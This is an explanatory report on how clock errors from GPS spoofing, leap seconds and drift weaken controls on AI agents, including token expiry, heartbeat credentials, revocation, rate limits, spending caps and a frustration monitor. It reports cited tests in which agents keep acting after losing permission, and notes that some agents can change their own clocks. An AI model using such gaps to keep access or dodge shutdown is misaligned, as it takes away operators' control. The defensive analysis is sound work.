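GPS has also broadcast the wrong time by accident. On 26 January 2016, when operators removed the oldest satellite from service, a fault in the ground software caused a 13-microsecond error in the correction that converts GPS time into UTC. Receivers don't use that correction to find their position, so navigation continued normally. Telecoms companies received alarms for hours, and the fault disrupted some digital radio broadcasts in Britain. But the error, like the one at Boulder, was far too small to affect a login or an access token.

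A much larger error occurred at a satellite navigation conference in Portland, Oregon, in September 2017. A GPS simulator, which generates artificial signals for testing receivers, leaked its signal into the exhibition hall. Visitors' phones picked it up and showed a date in 2014. The leak was accidental, but it had the same effect as spoofing. A phone set to that date would reject a certificate issued in 2017 and might accept one that expired in 2015.

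The third kind of error comes from the design of GPS. The original signal stores the week number in ten bits, so the count returns to 0 after week 1,023. This happened on 6 April 2019. Receivers with suitable software identified the correct cycle, but others went back 1,024 weeks, to August 1999. New York City's municipal wireless network went down for days. The count will next reset in November 2038, although newer GPS signals have a longer week number.

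The 2016 fault came from GPS itself and affected users everywhere, but it was tiny. In the other two cases, the satellites worked correctly but the receivers produced the wrong date. An operator therefore can't assume a clock is right just because GPS reports no faults.

### Defences and their limits

Aircraft crews have few ways to protect their clocks. Pen Test Partners reports that their handbooks generally tell them to switch to local time, which doesn't follow GPS, when they suspect or expect spoofing. This works only if a pilot acts soon enough. OPSGROUP found that many crews believed they could turn off the GPS receiver by deselecting it as a navigation source, but the receiver stays on and other systems continue to use its data.

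A limit on sudden changes, like the one in Windows domain controllers, would stop the largest errors. As with NTP, it would not stop a spoofer who changed the time gradually or protect a receiver that has just started.

**Signal authentication.** Civil receivers can check that Galileo's navigation data is genuine by using Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which the European Union declared operational in July 2025. The satellites send authentication codes with their data and broadcast the key to those codes about half a minute later. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a series that Galileo has signed, then uses it to check the codes. To send a false date, a spoofer would have to produce valid codes before the key was public.

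OSNMA requires the receiver to have an independent clock that is accurate to within tens of seconds, or a few minutes in a slower mode. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make valid codes for false data. A receiver whose clock was ten minutes slow could accept that data because, by its own clock, the key would still be secret. NTS has a similar problem at startup.

OSNMA also authenticates the data but not the signal's arrival time. An attacker could record genuine signals and replay them slightly later, which would set the receiver's clock behind. The independent clock limits that delay, so the remaining error would matter to a mobile network but hardly to a token that lasts an hour.

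Few aircraft can benefit from OSNMA yet. Airliners generally rely on GPS alone, and its civil signals have no equivalent service in regular operation. Murphy lists OSNMA among the subjects standards bodies are still working on, along with a standard for a new generation of aircraft receivers that they expect to publish in early 2027.

**Several constellations.** A receiver can compare GPS with Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. If a spoofer imitates only GPS, the false signals won't match the other three systems. OPSGROUP expects this to help only for a short time, because a spoofer can add the other systems by changing the equipment's settings. However, imitating more signals leaves less transmitter power for each one, which reduces the spoofer's range.

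Most aircraft receivers compare GPS satellites with each other. They calculate the position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time, and discard a satellite that disagrees with the rest. Engineers designed this check to find one faulty satellite, so it detects nothing wrong when all the signals are false but consistent with each other. NTP clients have the same problem when most of their servers share an error.

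**Local atomic clocks.** A site can keep its own atomic clock, correct it by satellite, and let it run alone when the signal fails, a mode engineers call holdover. Inside GNSS's *Saab, Royal Navy Demonstrate Radar Network Synchronization Without GNSS Timing* (2026) describes a test in Britain in June 2026. Several radars at separate sites tracked live targets using only their own cold-atom clocks for timing. These clocks keep time by measuring atoms cooled to very low temperatures. To combine their data, the radars need to agree on the time to within billionths of a second.

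Controls on agents need far less accuracy. A rubidium clock, a common type of atomic clock, drifts by roughly a microsecond a day, and even the 15 parts per million of an ordinary computer clock adds up to only nine seconds in a week. It is harder to know when to stop following the satellites. Jamming is obvious because the signal disappears, but a spoofed signal looks normal, so a system without a separate check would keep correcting a good clock to match a false time.

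**Stronger signals from low orbit.** GPS signals are weak because the satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up. *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale* (Cockfield, 2026) reports that the company Xona is testing a satellite in a much lower orbit, Pulsar-0, whose signals are around 100 times stronger. The power received from a jammer falls with the square of the distance, so a given jammer would have to be ten times closer to have the same effect. A spoofer close to the receiver could still overpower the stronger signals, and their strength doesn't prove where they came from. A receiver needs at least four satellites in view to work out its position, but if it already knows its position, it can get the time from one.

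Murphy concludes that satellite navigation can become only so robust, and that aircraft will continue to need other sources of position and time.

### Mobile networks and data centres

The documented case closest to a data centre is a mobile network. Base stations need very accurate time so that neighbouring ones don't transmit over each other, and many get it from satellites. Turk Telekom and Calnex, a maker of test equipment, took measurements during interference at the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026. RNTF's *Telecom relying just on GNSS disrupted* (2026) summarises their results. When a base station lost the satellites, it had no other source to check the time it received over the network. It could keep transmitting on the wrong time without detecting the error, which caused poor service or none, including for customers of other operators.

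The failure was silent at the base station, and only users noticed it. But timing errors of just a few microseconds can disturb a mobile network, so the case doesn't show that satellite interference can cause the errors of minutes or hours that would affect an agent's credentials.

Such errors could also reach ordinary computers through NTP servers that follow GPS. The abstract of the DEF CON talk *Using GPS Spoofing to control time* (2017) announced a demonstration of ways to change the time on these servers, though not an attack on a working data centre. The aviation and telecoms reports don't describe false satellite time reaching a data centre's clocks, but this is little reassurance because they weren't meant to find such cases.

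Unlike an aircraft's GPS receiver, a data centre's doesn't move, so a sudden change in its computed position is a clear sign of spoofing. This check would catch the kind of false signals found near conflict zones, which usually give aircraft the wrong position. It would miss signals that were all delayed by the same amount, because those change the computed time but not the position.

Comparing the receiver with other time servers also helps, as long as those servers use distant receivers or their own atomic clocks. If all of a site's time servers have antennas on the same roof, one transmitter can spoof them all, and the machines that run agents will get the same false time from every server.

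## Agent credentials that expire by date or by missed heartbeat

An agent's credentials determine which systems it can use, and their expiry dates determine for how long. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for these credentials. A group from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Okta and three other companies wrote it in July 2026 as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The draft recommends short-lived credentials and requires each one to include its expiry time. The harness or another program obtains the credentials at run time and renews them automatically. The model must never receive them, so that a malicious instruction on a web page can't make it reveal them.

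Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as protection against theft and an alternative to revocation. When an agent loses its permission, the issuer stops renewing its credential and lets it expire, rather than notifying every service. This is simpler to run, but the credential expires only when the verifier's clock reaches the expiry date, whereas a revocation takes effect when a message arrives.

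The July draft doesn't specify how accurate that clock must be, where it should get the time, or what a verifier should do if it has reason to doubt the time. The draft does apply the security advice of the standards it builds on, so any such requirement would have to come from those. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, so the rules may still change.

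### The dates in a signed token

One of the formats the draft allows is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, defined. A typical token contains a header, a set of statements called claims, and a signature. A verifier that has the issuer's key can check the token without contacting the issuer. Three of the claims concern time:

- "exp" is the expiry. The verifier must refuse the token from this moment on.
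- "nbf", short for "not before", is the start. The verifier must refuse the token until then.
- "iat" is the time of issue, from which a verifier can work out the token's age.

Each is a count of seconds since the start of 1970. The expiry in Jones's example, 1300819380, is 18:43:00 UTC on 22 March 2011.

All three claims are optional in the JWT standard, so the draft's requirement to state an expiry is stricter. Jones also lets a verifier add some leeway to the expiry and the start, "usually no more than a few minutes", but sets no maximum. The definitions tell the verifier to use the current date and time without specifying a source for it. With both dates present, a verifier accepts the token while

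nbf − leeway ≤ the verifier's clock < exp + leeway

Suppose an issuer whose clock is correct creates a token at 12:00 that is valid from 12:00 to 12:05, and the verifier allows one minute of leeway. The table gives the true times at which the verifier would accept the token.

| Verifier's clock | Token has a start and an expiry | Token has only an expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12:00 to 12:06 | 12:00 to 12:06 |
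| 1 minute slow | 12:00 to 12:07 | 12:00 to 12:07 |
| 10 minutes slow | 12:09 to 12:16 | 12:00 to 12:16 |
| 10 minutes fast | Never | Never |

The start date makes a large clock error visible, though a slow verifier still accepts the token for too long. When the clock is ten minutes slow, the verifier refuses every new token for its first nine minutes, so agents stall and somebody investigates. Without the start date, new tokens work at once and nobody notices that they also work for ten minutes too long. Kerberos gets the same partial protection by refusing messages that appear to come from the future.

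A verifier could use the time of issue in the same way, but the standards don't specify whether it should. OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, allows the same optional leeway for expiry. But a comment submitted to its maintainers, *the iat claim and clock skew issues*, points out that the standard has no specific rule for a token that seems to have been issued slightly in the future. One verifier may therefore refuse new tokens while another with an equally slow clock accepts them.

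Kasselman and colleagues also allow the verifier to query the issuer about whether a token is still active. The issuer checks the expiry against its own clock, so the verifier's clock doesn't matter. If the same issuer clock set the expiry, a constant error cancels out. This check requires a network request, so the verifier can't do it when the issuer is unreachable.

### How short a token can be

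Okta, which sells login systems to companies, doesn't let customers set an access token's lifetime below five minutes, even for AI agents. A customer can attach custom code that requests a lifetime in seconds, but the minimum still applies. Okta plans to lower the minimum for agents. Until then, it advises customers to add their own checks when a token is issued and to design agents to tolerate the five-minute minimum.

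One minute of leeway adds 20% to the life of a five-minute token but doubles the life of a one-minute token. An operator who shortens the token without reducing the leeway therefore gets less benefit than the new lifetime suggests.

Automatic renewal also depends on a clock. If an agent's software uses a slow clock to decide when to renew, it may renew too late and have its requests refused. If the clock is fast, the software renews too often, which only adds traffic.

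### Lifetime at machine speed

A minute of unwanted access matters more when the user is a program. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, measures the exposure by multiplying the number of operations per second by the credential's lifetime in seconds. A person who makes one request a second can make 60 in the last minute of a revoked credential. A system that makes 10,000 a second can make

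10,000 × 60 = 600,000

Parakhin's formula assumes that the verifier's clock is right. Leeway and clock lag both extend the time, so a fuller version is

operations = speed × (lifetime + leeway + the verifier's lag)

If the verifier is ten minutes slow and allows no leeway, the 600,000 operations become 6.6 million.

The rate of 10,000 a second is for a large cloud system. An agent that waits for a model's answer before each step is much slower, but it can write a script that calls a service in a loop without waiting for the model.

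Parakhin proposes limiting the number of operations instead of the time. Each credential allows, for example, 50 operations, after which the agent must ask for another. If the issuer has revoked the permission, it refuses, so the agent can make at most 50 unauthorised operations at any speed. Parakhin compared this with three other methods in a simulation that advanced in equal steps called ticks. One agent made 100 operations per tick, and the issuer revoked its permission at the start:

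| Method | Setting | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for expiry | Lifetime of 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Check with the issuer at intervals | Every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Notify the agent of the revocation | Network delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
| Limit the number of operations | 50 per credential | 50 |

These results follow directly from the settings, so they illustrate the formula but don't test it against a real system. The operation limit's advantage also depends on how fast the agents act. In a second simulation, ten slower agents acted at random, and the operation limit allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations, slightly more than the 29.9 under expiry. In a third, the operation limit did 184 times better than expiry, but the credential's lifetime was ten times as long as the simulation, so it could not expire before the simulation ended.

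Parakhin concludes that agents performing more than about ten operations a second shouldn't hold credentials limited only by time. An operation limit needs no clock, so it still works when the time is in doubt. But it doesn't protect against a single very harmful operation, such as deleting a database, and Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could choose its 50 operations to do the most damage. A stolen credential with unused operations would also remain valid indefinitely unless it had an expiry date, so the two limits work best together.

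### Permissions passed from one agent to another

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, which need their own permissions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, June 2026) proposes that an agent should be able to pass on only permissions it already has, and that a delegated permission should never outlast the one it came from. The design records the whole chain of delegation, including the time and lifetime of each step. Every lifetime must be finite, so a long-running job needs repeated renewals, each of which appears in the audit record.

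The limit on lifetimes isn't enough by itself. Suppose a manager gives a planning agent access to a code repository for 60 minutes at 12:00, and at 12:50 the planning agent gives a coding agent access for 60 minutes. The second lifetime is no longer than the first, yet it would run until 13:50. Another rule in Tallam's design prevents this. Each action requires a permission that is still valid at every step of the chain, and the manager's grant expires at 13:00. The coding agent therefore loses access at

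the earliest value of (time of delegation + lifetime) in the chain

This limits the harm from one wrong clock among the delegating agents. If the planning agent's clock is an hour fast, it dates its delegation too late, but the manager's grant still ends at 13:00. The system that checks the chain is a greater weakness because it compares every step with a single clock. If that clock is ten minutes slow, the whole chain stays valid until 13:10.

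Tallam argues that an auditor can reproduce any decision from four inputs: the chain of delegation, the proposed action, the policy and the state of the session. But the procedure begins by removing expired permissions, which requires the current time. Unless the session state includes the time, the auditor also needs to know what the clock read when the system made the decision, and the design doesn't list this as an input.

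### Credentials that depend on a heartbeat

Expiry dates are a problem when an operator needs to stop a group of agents immediately. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that starts 50 sub-agents, each with a token valid for an hour. The main agent begins to produce insecure code, and the operator shuts it down. But the sub-agents, which Deochake calls "zombie agents", can continue to change and deploy code until their tokens expire.

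In Deochake's scheme, a sub-agent's credential works only while its parent agent keeps sending out a signed message called a heartbeat. With the recommended settings, it works like this:

1. The parent creates a key and a credential for each sub-agent. The credential is tied to the parent's heartbeat key. Verifiers store the public half of that key in advance.
2. The parent divides time into ten-second periods and numbers them using its own clock. In each period it signs a heartbeat containing the current number and sends it to the sub-agents.
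3. When a sub-agent wants to use a service, the service sends it a nonce. The sub-agent signs the nonce together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The service works out the current period from its own clock and refuses any heartbeat more than three periods old. It also checks both signatures and confirms that the heartbeat came from the right parent.

The service doesn't need to contact the parent or the issuer, so the scheme works even if the network between them has failed. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop, and the sub-agents' credentials soon become useless without anyone having to message the sub-agents.

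The nonce proves that the sub-agent has just signed its message, but not that the parent is still running, because the parent signed the heartbeat earlier and never saw the nonce. The service relies on its clock to check whether the parent is still running.

### How long a stopped agent can continue

Deochake proves a limit on the time between stopping the parent and the last moment at which a sub-agent can use its credential:

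W_z ≤ W_max + Δ_h + ε

W_z is that time. W_max is the maximum age the service allows for a heartbeat, Δ_h is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's clock. If W_max is 30 seconds, Δ_h is 10 seconds and ε is 1 second, the limit is 41 seconds.

For example, suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00, the start of a new period, and the operator stops the parent immediately afterwards. The service accepts the heartbeat during that period and the next three, so if its clock is right, it accepts the heartbeat until 12:00:40. If its clock is one second slow, it does so until 12:00:41. If its clock is ten minutes slow, it does so until 12:10:40, and stopping the agents takes more than ten minutes instead of 40 seconds.

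The proof holds only if the clock error has a known limit. Deochake assumes the error is smaller than the maximum heartbeat age, which is 30 seconds here. An operator can't use the formula to check whether a particular machine meets this assumption.

People will notice a very slow clock only if the service refuses heartbeats that seem to come from the future. Deochake's written procedure refuses only old heartbeats, although future ones were also refused in the reported tests. If a service that is ten minutes slow refuses future heartbeats, agents with running parents can't log in and the fault is obvious, though a stopped sub-agent can still use its last heartbeat for 40 seconds, starting at 12:10:00. If the service accepts future heartbeats, everything appears normal and stopped sub-agents keep their access for the full ten minutes and 40 seconds. Implementations should therefore include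 a check for future heartbeats.

The parent numbers the periods, so a fast clock on the parent causes the same problem as a slow clock on the service. The parent is also an agent, and some agents can change the clocks on their own machines, as described in a later section.

Deochake tested the service with a slow clock. The measured time rose from 40 seconds with no clock error to 50 seconds when the clock was 10 seconds slow, 70 seconds when it was 30 seconds slow, and 80 seconds when it was 45 seconds slow, all within the formula's limit. A fast clock shortened the time, and once the clock was more than 30 seconds ahead, the service refused even agents whose parents were still running.

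Deochake regards this pattern as favourable because NTP usually corrects clocks by moving them forward, which would cause refusals rather than extra access. This argument is weak because a clock that needs to move forward was behind until the correction, and stopped agents had longer access during that time.

### Tests with running agents

Most of the basic timing tests matched the theory. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, sub-agents lost access after 39.2 seconds, within the 40-second limit. In a test with three levels of agents and a limit of 8 seconds, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds. Deochake counts this as a pass, although it is slightly over the limit.

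Other tests used agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They worked in a closed test environment on tasks such as reviewing code and querying a database:

- **Stopping the parent.** Five agents with one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds that the test continued. With heartbeat credentials, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none afterwards. The limit in this test was 20 seconds.
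- **Malicious instructions.** Deochake told an agent to ignore authentication errors and continue working. When the only safeguard was a filter around the model, the agent made 20 successful calls after its permission had ended. With heartbeat credentials, it made ten attempts and all of them failed.
- **Several levels.** Stopping the main agent in a group of 49 cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

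The model's age matters little for these results because the service checks the heartbeat and the model can't affect the outcome. A more capable agent might look for a service that doesn't check heartbeats, but the tests didn't examine this.

The tests also give a more realistic speed for agents that consult a model at every step. The five agents together made about four calls a second. At that rate, a 60-second token would allow about 235 unwanted calls, compared with 600,000 in Parakhin's example.

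Deochake reports that heartbeats cut the period of unwanted access by a factor of 90, but this compares 40 seconds with a one-hour token. Compared with a five-minute token, the shortest Okta allows, the factor would be 7.5.

### Costs and weak points of heartbeats

A heartbeat credential fails closed, so a network failure that blocks all heartbeats for about 40 seconds cuts off all the sub-agents, even if nobody has stopped the parent. In Deochake's simulation, losing 10% of heartbeats at random caused only 0.15% of valid requests to fail, because a sub-agent had to miss four in a row before losing access.

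The parent can reduce this risk by signing heartbeats in advance. But sub-agents can keep using these after the operator stops the parent, so each extra minute signed in advance can delay the shutdown by a minute. The alternative is to tell the verifiers to reject the parent's key, which requires the network connection that the scheme was meant to do without. They would also need that message if an attacker stole the key and began signing heartbeats.

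A second weakness comes from combining heartbeats with ordinary tokens. Deochake suggests giving the tokens a long life, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeat now controls when access ends. But Jones requires a verifier to ignore any claim it doesn't understand, unless the application has stricter rules. A service without heartbeat support could therefore ignore the heartbeat claims and accept the token for the full 24 hours. During a gradual rollout, some agents could keep access longer than before.

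Deochake also tried a version without clocks, for machines that may lack a reliable time source. The parent numbers its heartbeats in sequence, and the verifier accepts only a number one to three higher than the last one it saw. Deochake puts the limit at 30 seconds if heartbeats arrive in order. But without a clock, the verifier can't tell how long a sub-agent has kept a heartbeat before using it. If the parent stopped at number 100 and the verifier had last seen 98, a sub-agent could apparently present number 100 the next day. Like Parakhin's operation limit, the counter restricts how often a stopped agent can gain access but not when. Deochake leaves a full analysis of combining clocks with counters to future work.

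### Which clock errors are dangerous

Permissions that expire unless renewed are much older than AI agents. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, used them to keep copies of files consistent across a network. When a client computer fetched a file, the file server also gave it a lease, a promise not to change the file for a period such as ten seconds without the client's approval. Until the lease ran out, the client could use its own copy without checking with the server. If the client crashed or lost its connection, the server had to wait only for the lease to end before changing the file.

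Gray and Cheriton identified two clock errors that break the promise and two that only cause extra work. The client in their system corresponds to the verifier of a credential, since each must stop honoring the grant when its own clock reaches the expiry time. The server corresponds to the issuer.

| Clock error | Effect on a lease | Effect on a credential |
|---|---|---|
| Client or verifier is slow | The client uses an old copy after the server has changed the file | The verifier accepts an expired credential |
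| Server or issuer is fast | The server changes the file while the client still relies on its copy | The issuer sets the expiry too late |
| Client or verifier is fast | The client renews too early | The verifier refuses a valid credential |
| Server or issuer is slow | The client renews earlier than necessary | The issuer sets the expiry too early |

The last two errors cost a lease only some extra network traffic, but they can stop an agent's work.

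Gray and Cheriton also allowed for clock errors in the opposite direction from JWT. The client subtracts the possible error from its lease:

time the client can rely on = term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

If the lease is for ten seconds, delivery takes 0.1 seconds and the clocks may differ by one second, the client stops using its copy after 8.9 seconds. A JWT verifier instead favours availability over safety by adding its leeway to the expiry, so a five-minute token with one minute of leeway lasts for six. An issuer can get the safer result by setting an earlier expiry. If access must end by 12:05, and the verifier allows one minute of leeway and may be up to one minute slow, the issuer should set the expiry to 12:03.

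The clocks in a lease system don't have to show the same date, because the server can send a duration, such as "ten seconds", for the client to measure with its own timer. The two clocks then only have to run at nearly the same rate. emptysqua.re's *Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?* describes a similar system in which a leader holds the lease and other machines wait for it to end. The leader must start its timer first, and the others must wait slightly longer than the term to allow for differences in clock speed. If two clocks each drift by 15 parts per million in opposite directions, they differ by only 0.3 milliseconds after ten seconds. The method can still fail if the leader's machine is suspended and its timer stops counting.

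Heartbeat credentials can't use durations this way. The service receives the heartbeat from the sub-agent, possibly long after the parent signed it, and has no timer that started when the parent signed it. It could start one by exchanging messages with the parent, but that requires a network connection to the parent. The service has to compare dates to check a heartbeat without contacting anyone.

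### When a revocation doesn't reach every service

Expiry can serve as a backup when a revocation message fails to arrive. Kasselman and colleagues let services subscribe to revocation notices and require those services to act on them promptly. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (October 2026), Liu, Yu and Zhang showed how a notice can arrive safely and still have no effect.

Their system had eight gateways, which are programs that check an agent's permission before passing its request to a tool. Two receivers each forwarded revocations to four gateways. The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways but left all other connections working. The receiver confirmed that it had received and stored the revocation, but its four gateways never received it. Of the 225 requests in the test, 112 went to those four gateways, which carried out all of them. When the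 researchers restored the connection and repeated the test, the gateways refused every request.

The fraction of unauthorised requests, about half, reflects only how the researchers divided the work between gateways. They repeated the test 30 times on each of two sets of 16 machines and got the same count every time. They kept the machines' clocks within 10 milliseconds of the correct time, so clock error can't explain the result.

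Liu and colleagues then used an agent that could choose its next step after each answer. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model. The gateways refused all 31 of its later requests when revocation worked, but allowed 344 requests when one receiver couldn't pass on the revocation. Those 344 requests made 145 changes to files and databases.

A five-minute expiry could have ended the old permissions without any message reaching the gateways. This backup works only if the gateways' clocks are right. A network fault that cuts a gateway off from revocations may also cut it off from its time servers, but a few hours of clock drift would do little harm.

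### Operations that a service has already accepted

Even if every clock is right and every message arrives, ending a credential may not stop the agent's work. Suppose an agent's token expires at 12:05. At 12:04 the agent asks a payment service to send money at 18:00. The service checks the token, accepts the request and queues it. At 18:00 the service makes the payment without checking the token again.

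*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) describes an agent that reserves something with an outside provider and puts a message in a queue. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the agent's process has ended. A remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. The operator's three checks were all correct, but none of them covered the queue. An expiry date has the same limitation, because it applies only when a service checks the credential.

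Simply shutting down the remote worker could cause other problems, since it may also be doing work that somebody else authorised. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that stops only the work that depends on the withdrawn permission:

1. A central record marks the permission as ended, and the issuer grants nothing more under it.
2. Every service that could still carry out an operation sets up a block, which Zhu and Wang call a fence. From then on it refuses any operation that relies on the old permission.
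3. Each service reports the operations it accepted before the fence, and the services account for all messages still travelling between them.
4. Work that has a separate, valid permission can continue after the service formally transfers it to that permission.
5. The operator gets one of three answers: the permission can no longer cause anything new, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. Running out of time never counts as success.

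This procedure depends very little on clocks. Each service uses the order of entries in its own log to decide whether an operation came before or after its fence, and nobody compares timestamps from different machines. A wrong clock therefore can't make a late operation look early. One exception is when a service discards a message because its deadline has passed, since measuring that deadline requires a clock.

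Zhu and Wang tested the idea with a small program that didn't involve real providers. Cancelling the task didn't stop a scheduled operation in either run, and neither did marking the permission as ended without a fence. When the program did both and added a fence, it refused the operation, even after a restart. The procedure can't undo operations that services completed before their fences were in place. It also requires every service to support fences and report what it has accepted. If a provider does neither, the operator can't get a definite answer.

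## Rate limits, timeouts and monitors that measure elapsed time

A rate limit restricts how much an agent can do before its access expires. Rate limits, timeouts and some monitors measure elapsed time by subtracting one clock reading from another. If the clock is always ten minutes slow, the error cancels. These controls go wrong when the clock jumps between the two readings, or when their designer misjudged how fast the agent works.

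### Two ways to limit a rate

The simplest rate limit counts actions in a fixed window. If an agent may send 20 emails an hour, the software counts the emails sent since the hour began, refuses the 21st, and resets the count when the next hour begins. The agent can therefore send a burst of 40 emails around the boundary, 20 at 12:59 and 20 at 13:00.

The other common method is the token bucket. The tokens are units of permission and have nothing to do with access tokens. Each action uses one, and the bucket refills at a steady rate. Go's rate-limiting library implements a bucket that starts full. When the agent wants to act, the software first updates the number of tokens:

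tokens now = min(B, b + r × Δt)

B is the size of the bucket, b is the number of tokens at the last update, r is the number of tokens added per second, and Δt is the number of seconds since the last update. The agent may act if the bucket contains at least one token. For 20 emails an hour, B could be 20 and r would be 1/180, or one token every three minutes.

In any period of T seconds, the agent can take at most B + r × T actions, where B is the size of the bucket and r is its refill rate per second. With a bucket of 20 that refills at 20 per hour, the agent could send 40 emails in the first hour, 20 at once and 20 more as the bucket refills. With a bucket of five and the same refill rate, it could send 25.

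### What a clock change does to the allowance

The rate r is per second of real time, so Δt must be the number of seconds that really passed. The difference between two wall-clock readings equals that number only if nobody changed the clock in between. If somebody moved the clock by s seconds, the result is

tokens now = min(B, b + r × Δt + r × s)

Moving the clock forward adds tokens, up to a full bucket. Moving it backward makes s negative and removes tokens, and the formula has no lower limit. Suppose the agent has used its whole allowance by 12:10, when the clock changes by an hour. The table gives true times.

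| Change to the wall clock | Fixed window | Token bucket |
|---|---|---|
| None | Next email at 13:00 | Next email at 12:13 |
| One hour forward | 20 more emails at once | 20 more emails at once |
| One hour back | 20 more at once, or none until 14:00, depending on the code | None until 13:13 |

A programmer might avoid the negative balance by treating a negative Δt as zero and measuring the next interval from the new reading. The bucket then keeps its tokens when the clock goes back. But when somebody corrects the clock, the limiter counts the correction as an hour of waiting and fills the bucket.

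None of this happens with a monotonic clock. Go's documentation therefore specifies that its time functions use the monotonic reading for comparisons and subtractions. In its example, a program correctly times a 20-millisecond operation even if the wall clock changes partway through.

A monotonic clock isn't enough for every rate limit. A limit of 100 payments per calendar day needs the date. The clock also resets when the machine reboots, so a harness that saves its token count must either use the wall clock to work out how long the machine was off or add no tokens for that time. If the harness doesn't save the count, each restart gives the agent a full bucket.

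### Rates and totals

A rate limit caps how many calls an agent can make in a given period, but not how many it can make in total. An agent limited to ten model calls a minute, at five cents each, can still spend $720 a day. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases between 2023 and 2026 in which agents overspent. A loop that retries a failed step for a few cents each time can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan found the cases in public reports on GitHub, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

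A spending cap does restrict the total, and it needs no clock. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, a draft submitted to the IETF, computes what an agent may still spend as

remaining = total − consumed − reserved

The reserved amount covers actions the agent has started but not finished. Without it, several sub-agents could spend the same money. Suppose $6 remains and three sub-agents each check the balance before starting a $3 job. Each finds enough money, and together they spend $9. If each must reserve $3 first, the system refuses the third. Khan found this kind of fault in 11 catalogue entries and reproduced it in a test. A carelessly written program overspent in all 30 runs, while a counter that handled one request at a time never did.

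A cap also depends on knowing what an action will cost. Khan's software estimates the cost of a model call in advance, but the estimate is unreliable for reasoning models because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on the answer's length may not cover.

Some spending caps do need a clock. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), another IETF draft, gives separate refusal codes for an exhausted budget and an exhausted rate, but its example of a budget is €10,000 of payments per 24 hours. The software needs a clock to know when a new period begins, and if that clock jumped forward a day, the agent could spend another €10,000.

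The two drafts also treat unfinished actions differently. In Saha's design, the system releases reserved money if no report on the action arrives by a deadline, so if its clock is fast, it could release the money while the payment is still in progress. In Schrock's design, the system charges the money unless somebody can prove that the action never took effect, so the passage of time alone never restores it. The permission to spend still expires, so a wrong clock changes how long the agent can spend without changing the spending limit.

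### Cloudflare's leap-second failure

At midnight UTC on 1 January 2017, some lookups of website names failed at Cloudflare, a company that runs DNS and other services for websites. Graham-Cumming, in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, traced the fault to a belief that time cannot go backwards. To answer some queries, Cloudflare's software had to ask one of several internal resolvers, and it favoured the fastest. The failure developed in four steps:

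1. The software timed each resolver by subtracting two wall-clock readings.
2. The leap second set the clock back by one second, so replies that took a few milliseconds seemed to take a negative time.
3. The software combined each new measurement with earlier ones. After a few negative measurements, the smoothed value was negative too.
4. To choose a resolver, the software passed this value to a random-number function that can't accept a negative number. The function stopped with an error, and the lookup failed.

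At its peak, the fault affected about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare, and fewer than 1% of web requests ended in an error. Only a small number of machines in the company's 102 data centres failed. Engineers confirmed the problem at 00:34 and had a fix running on one machine by 00:55. They corrected the worst-affected machines within about 90 minutes, and the incident ended at 06:45.

The fix changed a single character so that, if time went backwards, the software would discard its record of a resolver's speed and start measuring again. Engineers also restarted the software to prevent the fault from recurring.

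A one-second error would hardly matter to a rate limit. In the email example, it amounts to 1/180 of a token. The damage came from code that could not handle a negative duration, so even a tiny backward clock step could break it.

Cloudflare had written the software in Go, which at the time gave programmers no standard way to read the monotonic clock. In a discussion on Go's issue tracker (2015), the developer Russ Cox had argued that time only moves forward on a well-run system. This was true of Google's servers, which spread a leap second over many hours. Less than four weeks after the outage, Cox wrote in a proposal to change Go that he had been wrong to hope programs could rely on the wall clock. Existing Go programs used the time to measure a duration in about 30% of the places where they read it. Cox also pointed out that a leap second reaches every machine at once, so all copies of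 a program can fail together, including the spares.

Go's timers once had the same fault. If a program asked to wait one minute and the clock then went back an hour, it waited 61 minutes. With the same clock change, a harness that used such a timer would let a run with a 30-minute limit continue for 90 minutes. Go's developers had already moved the timers to the monotonic clock before the outage, and version 1.9 did the same for measurements of elapsed time.

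### A monitor that depends on the agent's pace

A control can measure elapsed time correctly and still fail. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) studies a monitor meant to detect when a coding agent is in trouble and somebody should step in. The monitor applies fixed rules to each action to update scores for 18 modelled emotions. Errors, for example, raise the frustration score, which then fades towards a resting level of 0.10, halving the remaining distance every 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm on any action that leaves the frustration score at 0.7 or above.

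The study began with a mistake in Modgil's earlier work, which had found that the alarm was on almost constantly and concluded that frustration built up faster than it faded. A later check showed that the test software had given the monitor an elapsed time of zero between actions, so the score never faded.

Modgil then varied the time between actions when replaying recordings of a coding agent working on 20 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Each recording contained 25 to 59 actions but no timestamps, so Modgil spaced the actions equally, with gaps of between 0 and 600 seconds.

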